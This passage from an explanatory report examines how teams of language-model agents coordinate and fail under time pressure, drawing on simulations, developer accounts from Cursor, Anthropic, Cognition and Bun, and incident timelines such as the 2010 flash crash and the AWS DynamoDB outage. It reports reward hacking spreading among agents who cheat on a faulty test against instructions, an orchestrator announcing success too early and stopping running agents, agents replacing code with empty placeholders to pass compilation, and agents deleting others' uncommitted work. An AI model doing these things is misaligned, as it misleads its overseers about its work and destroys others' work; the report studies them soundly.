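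At each planning round, the orchestrator received a fresh summary of the situation, including how old each observation was, instead of its whole history. COHERENT's planner received everything that had happened so far, so some of the weakness Yu and colleagues found may come from that design and not from central control itself. Mendoza and colleagues' evidence also supports a mixture of central and local control, this time with the center in charge. The main limit of their system is that the user has to declare beforehand which changes on the map call for a new plan. Other kinds of trouble reach the orchestrator only when a task fails or the robots finish.

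### Lost messages and false reports

Central control depends on reports reaching the center and orders reaching everyone else. Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, tested what happens when that communication fails. Four simulated defenders had to keep two or four intruders out of a region for forty seconds. Every agent on both sides ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model from Google. There were three kinds of defending team:

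- In the commander team, one defender's model assigned a task to everyone.
- In the auction team, each defender scored the tasks it could do, and its model could adjust the scores within narrow limits. The defenders exchanged their scores as bids, and ordinary code settled who took which task.
- In the independent team, each defender simply took the task it scored highest.

A breach means an intruder got in. The table shows each team's breach rate, averaged over every condition except false reports, and how many percentage points that rate changed when communication got worse.

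| Team | Breach rate | Messages lost in bursts | One defender sends false reports | Short radio range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | 32% | +10 | +12 | +18 |
| Auction | 15% | 0 | +5 | −2 |
| Independent | 29% | +8 | +3 | +12 |

Each change was measured by comparing 60 games with 60 others, so most of the changes could be due to chance. The exception is the commander team's 18-point rise under short radio range. In those games, only 61 percent of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. An auction-team defender that lost contact could still act on its own bids.

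The auction mattered as much as the defenders' freedom to act alone. With perfect communication, two or more independent defenders were on the same task in 68 percent of checks, while the auction team never duplicated a task in 2,035 checks. With short radio range, the auction team duplicated tasks in 27 percent of checks but had no more breaches than with perfect communication.

So local judgment did best when a fixed rule resolved the conflicts. But the commander's poor results were partly due to its model, which sent agents to look for intruders in only 16 of 39,077 assignments. Ullah and colleagues also tried GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, as commander. Its team had breaches in 8 of 60 games with perfect communication and 4 of 60 with false reports, compared with 15 and 22 for the weaker commander's team. They compared the two commanders only under these two conditions, so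 the effect of a short radio range on a strong commander is unknown.

Giving the defenders more freedom helped only if their model was good. When Ullah and colleagues let each cheap model rewrite the scoring weights, the auction team's breach rate rose from 15 to 53 percent. With that freedom, perfect communication and four intruders, the cheap model's team had breaches in 23 of 30 games, while GPT-6.1 Sol's team had them in 7 of 30.

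Some teams also lost members in a smaller test with birds and civilian drones in the air, where a collision disabled the defender. Over five games, each team on the cheap model lost three to five of its twenty defenders, while GPT-6.1 Sol's teams lost none.

The false reports always came from a defender other than the commander, so the study didn't test a corrupted commander. Its results also seem to conflict with earlier work. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, studied how teams cope with members who often make mistakes. Ullah and colleagues note that a hierarchy proved the most resilient in that text-based work. But the faults were different, because a supervising agent can reread bad writing and reject it, while a commander who cannot see an intruder has no easy way to check a report of its position.

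The most important omission is time. Ullah and colleagues stopped the simulation whenever a model was thinking. A typical call took 2.0 seconds for the cheap model and 5.7 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only a tenth of a second passed in the game. They did this to compare the teams' decisions without the effect of call speed, which is reasonable, but it removes the time pressure that creates Perrow's dilemma. In a running game, an agent on GPT-6.1 Sol could make about seven decisions in forty seconds, instead of one per second, and each would rest on information nearly six seconds old. The pause therefore helps the strong commander most, and that commander's results are the study's best evidence for central control.

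### Worlds that do not wait

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that reasoning models are conventionally trained in environments that stay still until the model acts. This suits programming, where the code doesn't change while the model thinks. Other researchers have measured what happens when the environment keeps changing.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 50 tasks in games and on simulated websites, such as winning an auction before the bidding closed. Six of the models were run under three clocks. The paused clock stopped while the model was thinking, and the live clock kept running. The third clock advanced one second for every 64 tokens the model produced, to measure the effect of long reasoning without the effect of slow servers. The table gives the share of tasks that two of the models completed when set to reason at length.

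| Model | Paused clock | Token clock | Live clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

The best of the twelve models completed 44 percent of the tasks under the live clock. More reasoning helped all six models when the clock was paused, but under the live clock it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 16 to 8 percent. Tang and colleagues traced 41 percent of the failures under the live clock to timing. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the sale of cancelled cruises, as the task required, but an update then put one back on sale. The model received the new screen six seconds later, waited ten more seconds and moved on, leaving the cancelled cruise open for booking.

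The agents were also slower than people in the games, taking 2.9 to 11.1 seconds between actions compared with 0.87 seconds for people. People succeeded at 72 percent of the games, and the best agent at 32 percent. On the websites, where players had to absorb unfamiliar rules quickly, the best agent succeeded at 52 percent of tasks and people at 7 percent. So agents that run on language models read faster than people but react more slowly. Organizations of such agents reach machine speed mainly because many agents work at once and the programs they start are fast, though a single decision by an orchestrator can still take longer than a person's reflex.

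Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) reported an even larger reversal in *The World Won't Wait*. They compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options in about half a second. GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of six kinds of game when the games paused. When the games kept running, it scored 1.5 out of 100 on average and Jev scored 13.5. By the doubling formula, a failure with a spread time of 5 seconds would reach about 14 parts in the 19 seconds before the planner issues its first order.

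Pan and colleagues then used the slow model, GPT-6.1 Sol, as a teacher. Between games, it studied Jev's failures, tried out corrections in paused copies of the game, and wrote short instructions. The researchers adopted these only if they improved Jev's results on separate tasks. Two rounds of this raised Jev's average from 13.5 to 24.2, though the slow model took no part in the play. This resembles how the Navy trains its crews, with one small model in place of the crew.

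Another way is to run fast and slow thinking side by side. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes AgileThinker, a system that combines quick reactions with longer planning while the game goes on. It did better than either kind of thinking alone as the games became harder and faster.

These results support combining a slow planner that prepares with a fast actor that responds. They are also the best direct measurements of how much thinking time can hurt. But the agents played alone, so the delays do not include collecting reports from a team or sending orders to it. The games also have fixed rules that a teacher can study at leisure, whereas a teacher preparing for a system accident would have to foresee the combination of failures. Speed alone was not enough, since Jev succeeded on all three attempts for only 8 percent of Tang and colleagues' tasks.

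### Repair without an orchestrator

If waiting for a planner takes too long, the agents nearest a failure could repair it themselves, but this often fails because no agent knows whose job the repair is. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this with explicit commitments.

When one agent asks another for work, the two agree on a record of the required result, the permissions, the budget, the timing, and how to tell when the work is done. The agent that accepts must deliver the result and report important changes. The agent that asked must keep checking on the work, verify the result, and step in if something goes wrong. The second agent may pass part of the work to a third on the same terms. Each agent orchestrates the work it has handed out, and no agent needs to see the whole plan. If an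 agent breaks its commitment, the one that asked for the work closes the record and can find a replacement, while unaffected work continues.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on mathematics, programming, and two sets of tasks that use several online services, one with deliberate failures and the other with changing workflows. In both of these sets, they divided the tools randomly among the agents so that no agent could do the job alone. All the methods had the same tools and budgets. The commitments improved task performance by up to 18.7 points over strong central and peer arrangements.

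The commitments also raised a "responsibility" score by 10.2 points. This score averages how often agents reported a failure, how often they then changed what they were doing, how often the change worked, and how much of the task they completed. The task results are better evidence than this score because it partly rewards the reporting that the commitments require.

This is the most favorable evidence for local repair, but the failures were easy to detect. Nguyen and colleagues counted a failure only when a tool or the surrounding software returned an explicit error, so the agents did not have to notice a problem hidden behind a normal reading, like the stuck valve at Three Mile Island. Commitments also exist only between agents that hand work to each other. In the online shop, the three agents that each added retries could all have kept their commitments, and no record would have made any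 of them responsible for the combined retries.

### How failures travel between agents

Links between agents can carry mistakes as well as help. Researchers often insert communication faults deliberately, because many are too rare, too dependent on timing, or too dangerous to wait for in a live system (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026). Jia, Deng and colleagues did this with teams of agents in *MAS-FIRE* (2026). They inserted fifteen kinds of fault, some within a single agent, such as lost memory, and some between agents, such as a storm of messages, according to Meiklejohn's summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026). They tested three existing agent systems with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.

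Pipelines, in which each agent passes its work to the next, were extremely vulnerable. Designs in which agents sent work back for correction had robustness scores of 79 to 91 percent. Perrow listed feedback loops as a sign of complexity, but here they gave agents a chance to catch errors before they spread.

The result most relevant to Perrow's dilemma comes from a fault in which Jia and colleagues told an agent to accept another agent's instructions unconditionally. Under this fault, GPT-5 had a robustness score of 6.3 percent and DeepSeek-V3 had 70.6 percent, although GPT-5 was generally the stronger model. Meiklejohn attributes the difference to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly, including bad ones. Agents may be able to switch easily between obeying and searching, but this result shows that an agent may obey so strictly that it doesn't question a mistaken order. This favors leaving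 agents some judgment of their own, though testing known faults cannot show how agents would handle a combination that nobody has listed.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting its flaws, spreads through much larger groups. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it.

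In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see six neighbors' submissions from the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the honest agents kept quiet, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds, a spread time of about two rounds.

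Some of the cheating began independently of the planted cheater. Only six of the 191 ordinary agents in each network, about 3 percent, could see its work directly, yet 11 percent cheated in the first round after it. Repeated failures by honest neighbors probably led some agents to cheat. In a separate test, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, though none of the code they saw was a cheat.

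The networks had no orchestrator, so the experiment cannot show whether a central structure would have contained the cheating. Smaller experiments suggest a central check is not enough to stop cheating if agents can still see earlier cheats. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that saw these cheats in the shared record cheated as well. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, copying fell only from 96 to 68 percent.

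The spread also depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Since every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, the results may not apply to failures that spread without agents copying each other, such as an overloaded database that harms other programs.

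Neighbors could also pass on corrections. When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 percent when they said nothing. In a smaller team experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat was labeled as accepted in the record: 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

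## Reports from developers who run large agent teams

The controlled experiments mostly used small teams and short tasks. Companies that sell coding agents have run hundreds of agents on one project for days or weeks, and several have described what went wrong and what they changed.

### Cursor's agents of equal rank

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, from early 2026, describes the company's attempts to have many agents build one large program together. Lin's team first organized the agents as peers. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task there and updated its status. To change the file, an agent had to take a lock, which kept the others out until the agent released it.

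Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Some held the file's lock too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. The developers then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for the whole program, the same weakness that Srinivasan and colleagues found in their teams of eight coders.

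### From one planner to a tree of planners

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the designs that replaced the peer structure. In one, a planner wrote out the whole plan, an executor gave the parts to workers, and a judge decided at the end whether another round was needed. This solved many of the coordination problems. But each round took as long as its slowest worker, and agents that had gone in a bad direction could not correct themselves until the next round.

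The team then gave planning and execution to a single agent that could revise the plan at any time, which came close to the fast central replanning that is supposed to remove Perrow's dilemma. The agent had to explore the code, plan, assign tasks, check on workers, merge their changes and judge when the job was done. It went to sleep at random, stopped agents that were still running, did the work itself, and announced success too early. Lin attributes these failures to the number of roles it had.

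The design that lasted is a tree. A root planner is responsible for the whole job and writes tasks but no code. It can hand part of the job to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker has its own copy of the code and talks to no other agent. When it finishes, it sends its planner a single report of results, concerns and surprises, so the planner can then revise its plan. Agents organized this way spent a week building a web browser, making up to about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the shared code) an hour. Lin reports that most runs peaked at several hundred agents. Simon Willison, a programmer who interviewed him, reports about 2,000 running at once, with about 300 on each machine.

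The team also removed a central check, an integrator agent that examined all the workers' changes before they entered the shared code. With hundreds of workers, the integrator became a bottleneck, as the queueing formula would predict, and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

The team also made its agents less tightly coupled by dropping a rule that every commit be free of errors. Under that rule, one typo could halt the whole system. Agents left their own tasks to fix it and overwrote each other's repairs. The team gave them slack by letting some errors stay in the shared code for a while. Other agents soon fixed these errors, and their number stayed small and steady. Lin adds that someone still has to clean up the code before release.

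### When several planners disagree

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) compared this system with a revised version. Both had planners and workers, and both had to write a program that behaves like SQLite, one of the most widely used database programs, from its 835-page manual alone. Cursor gave both versions the same models and the same time, and scored the results on a public set of test queries that the agents were not told about.

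The old version did worst with Grok 4.5 as both planner and worker. It made 68,000 commits in about two hours and had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, where agents had changed the same code in incompatible ways. That was about one conflict per commit, and the rate was still rising when Cursor paused the run. The new version made about a seventieth as many commits in the same time and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. After four hours, the new version passed 73 to 85 percent of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11 to 77 percent. The new version later passed all the tests with every mix of models.

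The old version's worst problem was that planners unaware of one another built the same component in different ways. The Grok run produced three packages for handling SQL. Theory predicts this problem when several copies of an orchestrator share the work. Planners that did know about each other sometimes kept undoing each other's changes to the same files.

Lin's remedies add central control at a few points. A planner must make the design decisions itself and may not leave the same question to two subplanners. Agents record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision carries a reference that the compiler checks. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents. A neutral agent also settles merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own.

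One remedy gives workers more freedom. The agents had been reluctant to change core code even when it needed changing. Now any agent may make a focused change outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and each agent that hits the failure reads the comment and adapts its own part. This combines central design decisions with local discretion, which Perrow thought was very hard to do. But the method depends on breaking the code on purpose, which is only acceptable when nobody is using the software.

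### Sixteen agents without an orchestrator

Anthropic reported success with a peer structure much like the one Cursor abandoned. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents wrote a C compiler in two weeks for nearly $20,000. There was no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control software made the second pick another. After each task, an agent decided for itself what to do next, usually choosing the next most obvious problem. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile Linux.

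The locks worked here partly because each covered one task, while Cursor's agents all waited for one lock on one file. Carlini's agents also ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Their hundreds of independent tests were probably more important, because an agent can work out what to do next from a failing test, without a planner. Much of the central planning was therefore in the tests, which Carlini chose and improved. He says most of his effort went into work of this kind.

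The arrangement broke down when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling it was one giant task rather than hundreds of small ones. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and left the rest to the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault involved the agents' share of the files, and further tests could narrow it down. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files without an orchestrator.

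This method could not isolate some bugs, because certain pairs of files worked separately but failed together. This is the simplest form of interactive complexity, and the agents needed another technique to find such pairs. Near the end, new features also kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic tests that every change had to pass. Carlini had only 16 agents, whereas Cursor had found that strict checks on every commit slowed hundreds of agents to a halt.

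### Changing advice about several agents

In June 2025, two companies drew almost opposite lessons from their own products. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a feature in which several Claude agents search for information together. A lead agent makes the plan, starts three to five subagents that search in parallel, and combines what they find, according to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*. On Anthropic's own test, the system did 90.2 percent better than a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.

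That gain may come more from token use than from the team's structure. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use alone explained 80 percent of the differences in performance. With equal token budgets, Kim and colleagues still found large gains from teams on financial analysis but almost none on web research. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* notes that the design is less suited to tightly interdependent work, such as coding.

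Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers not to build multi-agent systems. Its co-founder Walden Yan wrote that "in 2025, running multiple agents in collaboration only results in fragile systems" (quoted in harryfloyd, *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*). His example was a clone of the game Flappy Bird, split between two agents that could not see each other's work and made parts that did not match. In an interview (jxnl.co, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, 2025), he compared dividing a task among agents to a game of telephone, in which important information gets lost.

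By March 2026, Cognition was selling such a system. In Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), a coordinator divides a job among other Devins, each in its own virtual machine. The coordinator can read their complete records, send them corrections mid-task, and pause or stop them. The central authority in Perrow's account had none of these powers over a control room. Yan revised his advice in April, and Cognition now says that a "narrower class" of systems works, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one at a time changes the code. This is consistent with the March announcement only if the coordinator hands out pieces that do not overlap. ZenML's *Multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* reports that Cognition runs hierarchies of agents on week-long tasks and still has trouble training models to delegate and to communicate with each other.

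### Keeping 64 agents apart

The clearest case of separation is the rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from another programming language into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner did this with 64 Claude agents over 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. The agents had no orchestrator that could change the plan. They ran in fixed loops in which one agent wrote or fixed a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. Sumner watched the output for most of the 11 days and had Claude rewrite the loops when something went wrong.

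About two minutes after Sumner started the agents on all 1,448 files, they began interfering with each other because they shared one folder. One agent ran a command that sets aside every uncommitted change in the folder, including the other agents' work. Another brought the changes back, and then an agent ran a command that deletes them. Sumner banned all such commands, so that agents could only commit particular files. Giving each agent its own copy of the folder would have filled the disk, so Sumner later divided the agents among four copies.

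When the new code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the software listed them by package and file, and the loops divided the list among the agents. The compiler ran only at the start of each round, so the agents' tests did not interfere with one another. The agents then misread an instruction to make everything compile and replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

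| Case | Agents | Who could change the plan | When | What broke | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, equal rank | 20 | Every agent | When it claimed a task | Agents waited for the lock and avoided hard tasks | Separate planners and workers |
| Cursor, browser | Hundreds | Planners, each for its own part | After each worker's report | One error or one central check held up everyone | Allowed some errors and removed the check |
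| Cursor, SQLite | More than 1,000 over the old Grok run | Planners, each for its own part | After each worker's report | Planners duplicated and undid each other's work | Shared design documents and a neutral agent for conflicts |
| Anthropic, research | One lead and 3 to 5 subagents | The lead agent | It planned before the searches and combined the results after them | Poor fit for interdependent tasks | Used for questions that split into separate searches |
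| Anthropic, compiler | 16 | Each agent, for its own work | After each task | All 16 stuck on one bug | Tests that gave agents different bugs |
| Bun | 64 | A person | When he saw a problem | Agents disturbed each other's uncommitted work | Banned commands and four copies of the code |
| Devin | A coordinator and several others | The coordinator | At any time | Separate agents made choices that did not match | Isolated machines and one writer at a time |

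### Why mistakes in code can wait

The direction of change varied. Cursor moved from peers to central planning and then gave some freedom back to its workers. Cognition moved from one agent to a coordinator with several agents. Carlini kept a peer structure. But almost every developer separated the agents' work more, through private copies, narrower tasks or a single writer.

Cursor moved toward planners because it needed agents to take on the hard tasks and keep the design consistent. Perrow wanted central authority for a different reason, to stop trouble that spreads quickly. So Cursor's move may not count against his chart, which calls for local authority where interactions are complex and coupling is loose.

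Emergencies are also less dangerous in coding, because developers can use version control to return to an earlier committed version. During one restructuring, Cursor's browser was in a "heavily broken state", and the agents took a few days to make it work again, but nobody depended on it in the meantime. When the Grok run went out of control, Cursor could pause it. An online shop cannot leave its payment system broken for days, and pausing the agents would not stop a chain of retries that had already begun. Cursor's success with a steady rate of errors is therefore little evidence that the same approach would work in live systems.

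Even in coding, a few actions cannot be undone, such as deleting changes in Bun's shared folder that version control has not yet saved. Agents working together also shared a computer, and no orchestrator in these accounts planned for their use of the disk. One slow search command froze Sumner's disk for minutes at a time, and tests that used too much memory and disk space crashed his machine several times, even after he had limited what each could use. Lin's team likewise found hundreds of agents competing for one disk when they compiled at once.

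### What the builders leave out

These accounts come from people whose employers sell the agents, the models or both, and mostly describe projects that succeeded. Such projects are also unusual. *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, published by The Decoder, cites a study from late 2025 in which 68 percent of agents in commercial use ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

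None of these developers ran the same job under central and peer structures with everything else held equal. Cursor used different prompts and newer models in its successive designs, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with authority. The SQLite comparison is better because it held the models constant, but it can't show which change mattered, because Cursor changed many things at once and apparently ran each version only once per mix of models.

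The accounts also differ in how fully they report failures. Lin describes many in detail and discloses in a footnote that Cursor dropped one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from the comparison because its agents fell into runaway spirals and there was no time to adjust the prompts. Dropping it makes sense for a fair test of two versions, but it leaves out the case in which the new system behaved worst. Cognition's March announcement reports no failures.

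Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM, reviewed the code of Carlini's compiler and, according to Willison, compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might produce. A review of the finished code cannot show whether an orchestrator would have produced it faster. Course slides from UT Austin present the project as proof of what agents can do, but not as a reason to use sixteen of them by default.

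Some reports give little beyond the amount of work. In November, Willison (2026) described an Amazon program that imitates the company's cloud services for testing, written by a "huge swarm of agents" with 29,684 commits in its first three weeks. Commit counts can mislead. In Cursor's comparison, the Grok run that made 70 times as many commits was the one that failed.

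## Incident reports from automated systems that act faster than people

Unlike most coding projects, markets and cloud services usually cannot be paused for repairs. Ordinary software was acting in them faster than people could follow long before agents ran on language models. When such a system fails badly, regulators or the company that runs it often publish a timeline, which shows how long a correction took while the damage was growing. Most experiments with agents do not measure this.

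### The stock market crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American stock prices fell more than 5 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Investors were already nervous about European debt. Bart Chilton, a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit, but that the markets "went into shock" when one firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts worth over $4 billion. E-minis follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

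The program started at 2:32 p.m. and sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. For the first nine minutes, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, bought the contracts. Over the next three minutes they sold heavily, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Then they traded contracts back and forth among themselves because few other buyers were left. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, a program following the 9 percent rule sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then swap the same contracts until the volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, although no new buyer has appeared.

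Each firm controlled its own programs, each exchange set its own rules, and nobody was in charge of the whole market, so it was closer to a peer structure than a central one. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that by 2:45, long-term investors had sold about 80,000 E-minis, including 35,000 from the program, while other long-term investors had bought only about 50,000.

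The last part of the fall took about a second. Terrence Duffy, chairman of the company that runs the E-mini exchange, described it to Congress in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010). Sales by several firms pushed the price from just under 1,070 to 1,062. That set off a stop order, a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a certain level. The sale pushed the price to 1,058.25 and set off another stop order, which pushed it to 1,056. At its steepest, the price fell 12.75 points in half a second.

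At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It does this when stop orders would otherwise move the price by more than six points. During the pause, traders could still cancel or change their orders and enter most kinds of new ones. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price was back at 1,097. The selling program kept running until 2:51.

At the rate of that half second, the price would have fallen another 127 points, or about 12 percent, in five seconds. No person could have diagnosed the problem in that time, and neither could an orchestrator that needed several seconds for each action, like the agents that Tang and colleagues timed. The pause worked without a diagnosis because the rule only compared prices. In Perrow's terms, the rule combined central authority, since everyone trading the E-mini had to obey it, with very local knowledge,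 since it took no account of any other market.

The evidence that the pause caused the recovery is good but not conclusive. Duffy was defending his exchange, and by his own account new buyers had begun to absorb the sales at 1,056 at about the moment the pause began. His case is stronger because the stock market had no such pause and many individual stocks kept falling for minutes. According to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, about 14 percent of securities fell at least 10 percent below their 2:40 price, and some traded at one penny.

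Stock exchanges had their own safeguards, but these were not coordinated. When a stock moved sharply, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in it while other exchanges continued as normal. Duffy thought this made matters worse by sending orders to exchanges with fewer buyers. The regulators' staffs treated that as a hypothesis and noted the opposite view, that the slowdown attracted buyers. In the minutes before 2:40, two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to a third, NYSE Arca, under a rule for exchanges that repeatedly take more than a second to answer. A sharp enough fall in the Dow Jones index would have halted the whole market, but the index had fallen by just under 10 percent, and at that time of day a halt required a fall of 20 percent.

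In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that pauses trading in a stock for five minutes on every American exchange if its price moves 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The rule has to cover every exchange because traders could otherwise send their orders to one that was still trading.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American stocks. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of old code on its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The fullest account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

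The router ran on eight servers, and all of them still held a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight's staff installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its on-off switch. A technician did not install the new code on the eighth server, and nobody checked the installation.

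Knight's system started sending automatic e-mails at 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an hour and a half before the faulty trading began. The 97 e-mails named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, customer orders that reached the eighth server turned on Power Peg. It kept sending out smaller orders because it could no longer detect when the customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded when orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second.

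Senior staff saw a large position building up at the open. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account that held it also held positions from other sources. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the firm's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made orders on those servers activate Power Peg too. The repair spread the fault from one server to eight in a single step, equal to three doublings in the doubling formula.

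Otherwise, the damage followed something closer to a straight line than to doubling. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. That is an average of $2.5 million a second. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. At the average pace, an enforced limit would have stopped the trading in about a second.

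The Knight incident offers some support to people who expect fast central planning to remove Perrow's dilemma. The firm already had the information it needed to prevent the loss. An orchestrator that read every message and compared the software on the eight servers would have had 89 minutes before the market opened to find the difference. When damage grows steadily, a faster response also reduces it proportionally. Knight lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes, so a response ten times faster might have saved nine-tenths of the money.

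But the staff also had central authority over all eight servers, and by using it they spread the fault. They reasonably suspected that the newest change was to blame. A faster planner with the same suspicion would have made the same mistake earlier. Disconnecting the router would have worked whatever the cause, and the SEC criticized Knight for giving its staff no guidance on when to disconnect it.

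### Amazon's empty address list

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, programs in one of the main regions of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, could no longer find DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. The cause was the automatic system that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner checked the state of the equipment and regularly wrote a new plan of which addresses to give out. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, ran independently in separate zones and put the plans into effect.

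Two of the Enactors interfered with each other. The sequence below includes details from a talk by Craig Howard, who works on DynamoDB, as automatically transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in use, and began applying it to DynamoDB's various addresses.
2. An Enactor has to take a lock before it changes an address, so that the copies take turns. This Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row. It waited after each failure and fell far behind.
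3. The Planner kept writing newer plans.
4. A faster Enactor applied one of the newest plans to every address. It then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At the same time, the slow Enactor finally got the lock for the region's main address and put its old plan there, over the newer one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that check was now out of date.
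6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in use. DynamoDB's main address in the region then led nowhere.

The Enactors should have repaired this by applying the next plan. But each update also saves the plan in use, so that engineers can return to it if the new one fails. That plan no longer existed, so the save failed. Because an update takes effect either completely or not at all, no Enactor could install a new plan. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of a machine, but all three ran the same program and got stuck in the same way.

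People had to step in. Howard said that the team had practiced for cases like this, but most of its recovery tools depended on the Enactor, the part that had failed. Hundreds of alarms went off, and the one that pointed directly at the cause got lost among them. Sorting through them took 15 minutes. The records had long random names, which suited the software but slowed down tired engineers at night. The engineers identified the problem at 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m.

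That is 157 minutes, including 50 spent finding the cause. A planner that found it instantly would still have left 107 minutes of repair, about two-thirds of the total. Agents could perhaps have shortened the repair too, since much of it was work on software. When AWS engineers later had Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, search the logs, it pointed to a failure that occurred more than a minute after the fault began. Howard said it had found an effect rather than the cause, though it narrowed the search considerably. Current models would probably do better.

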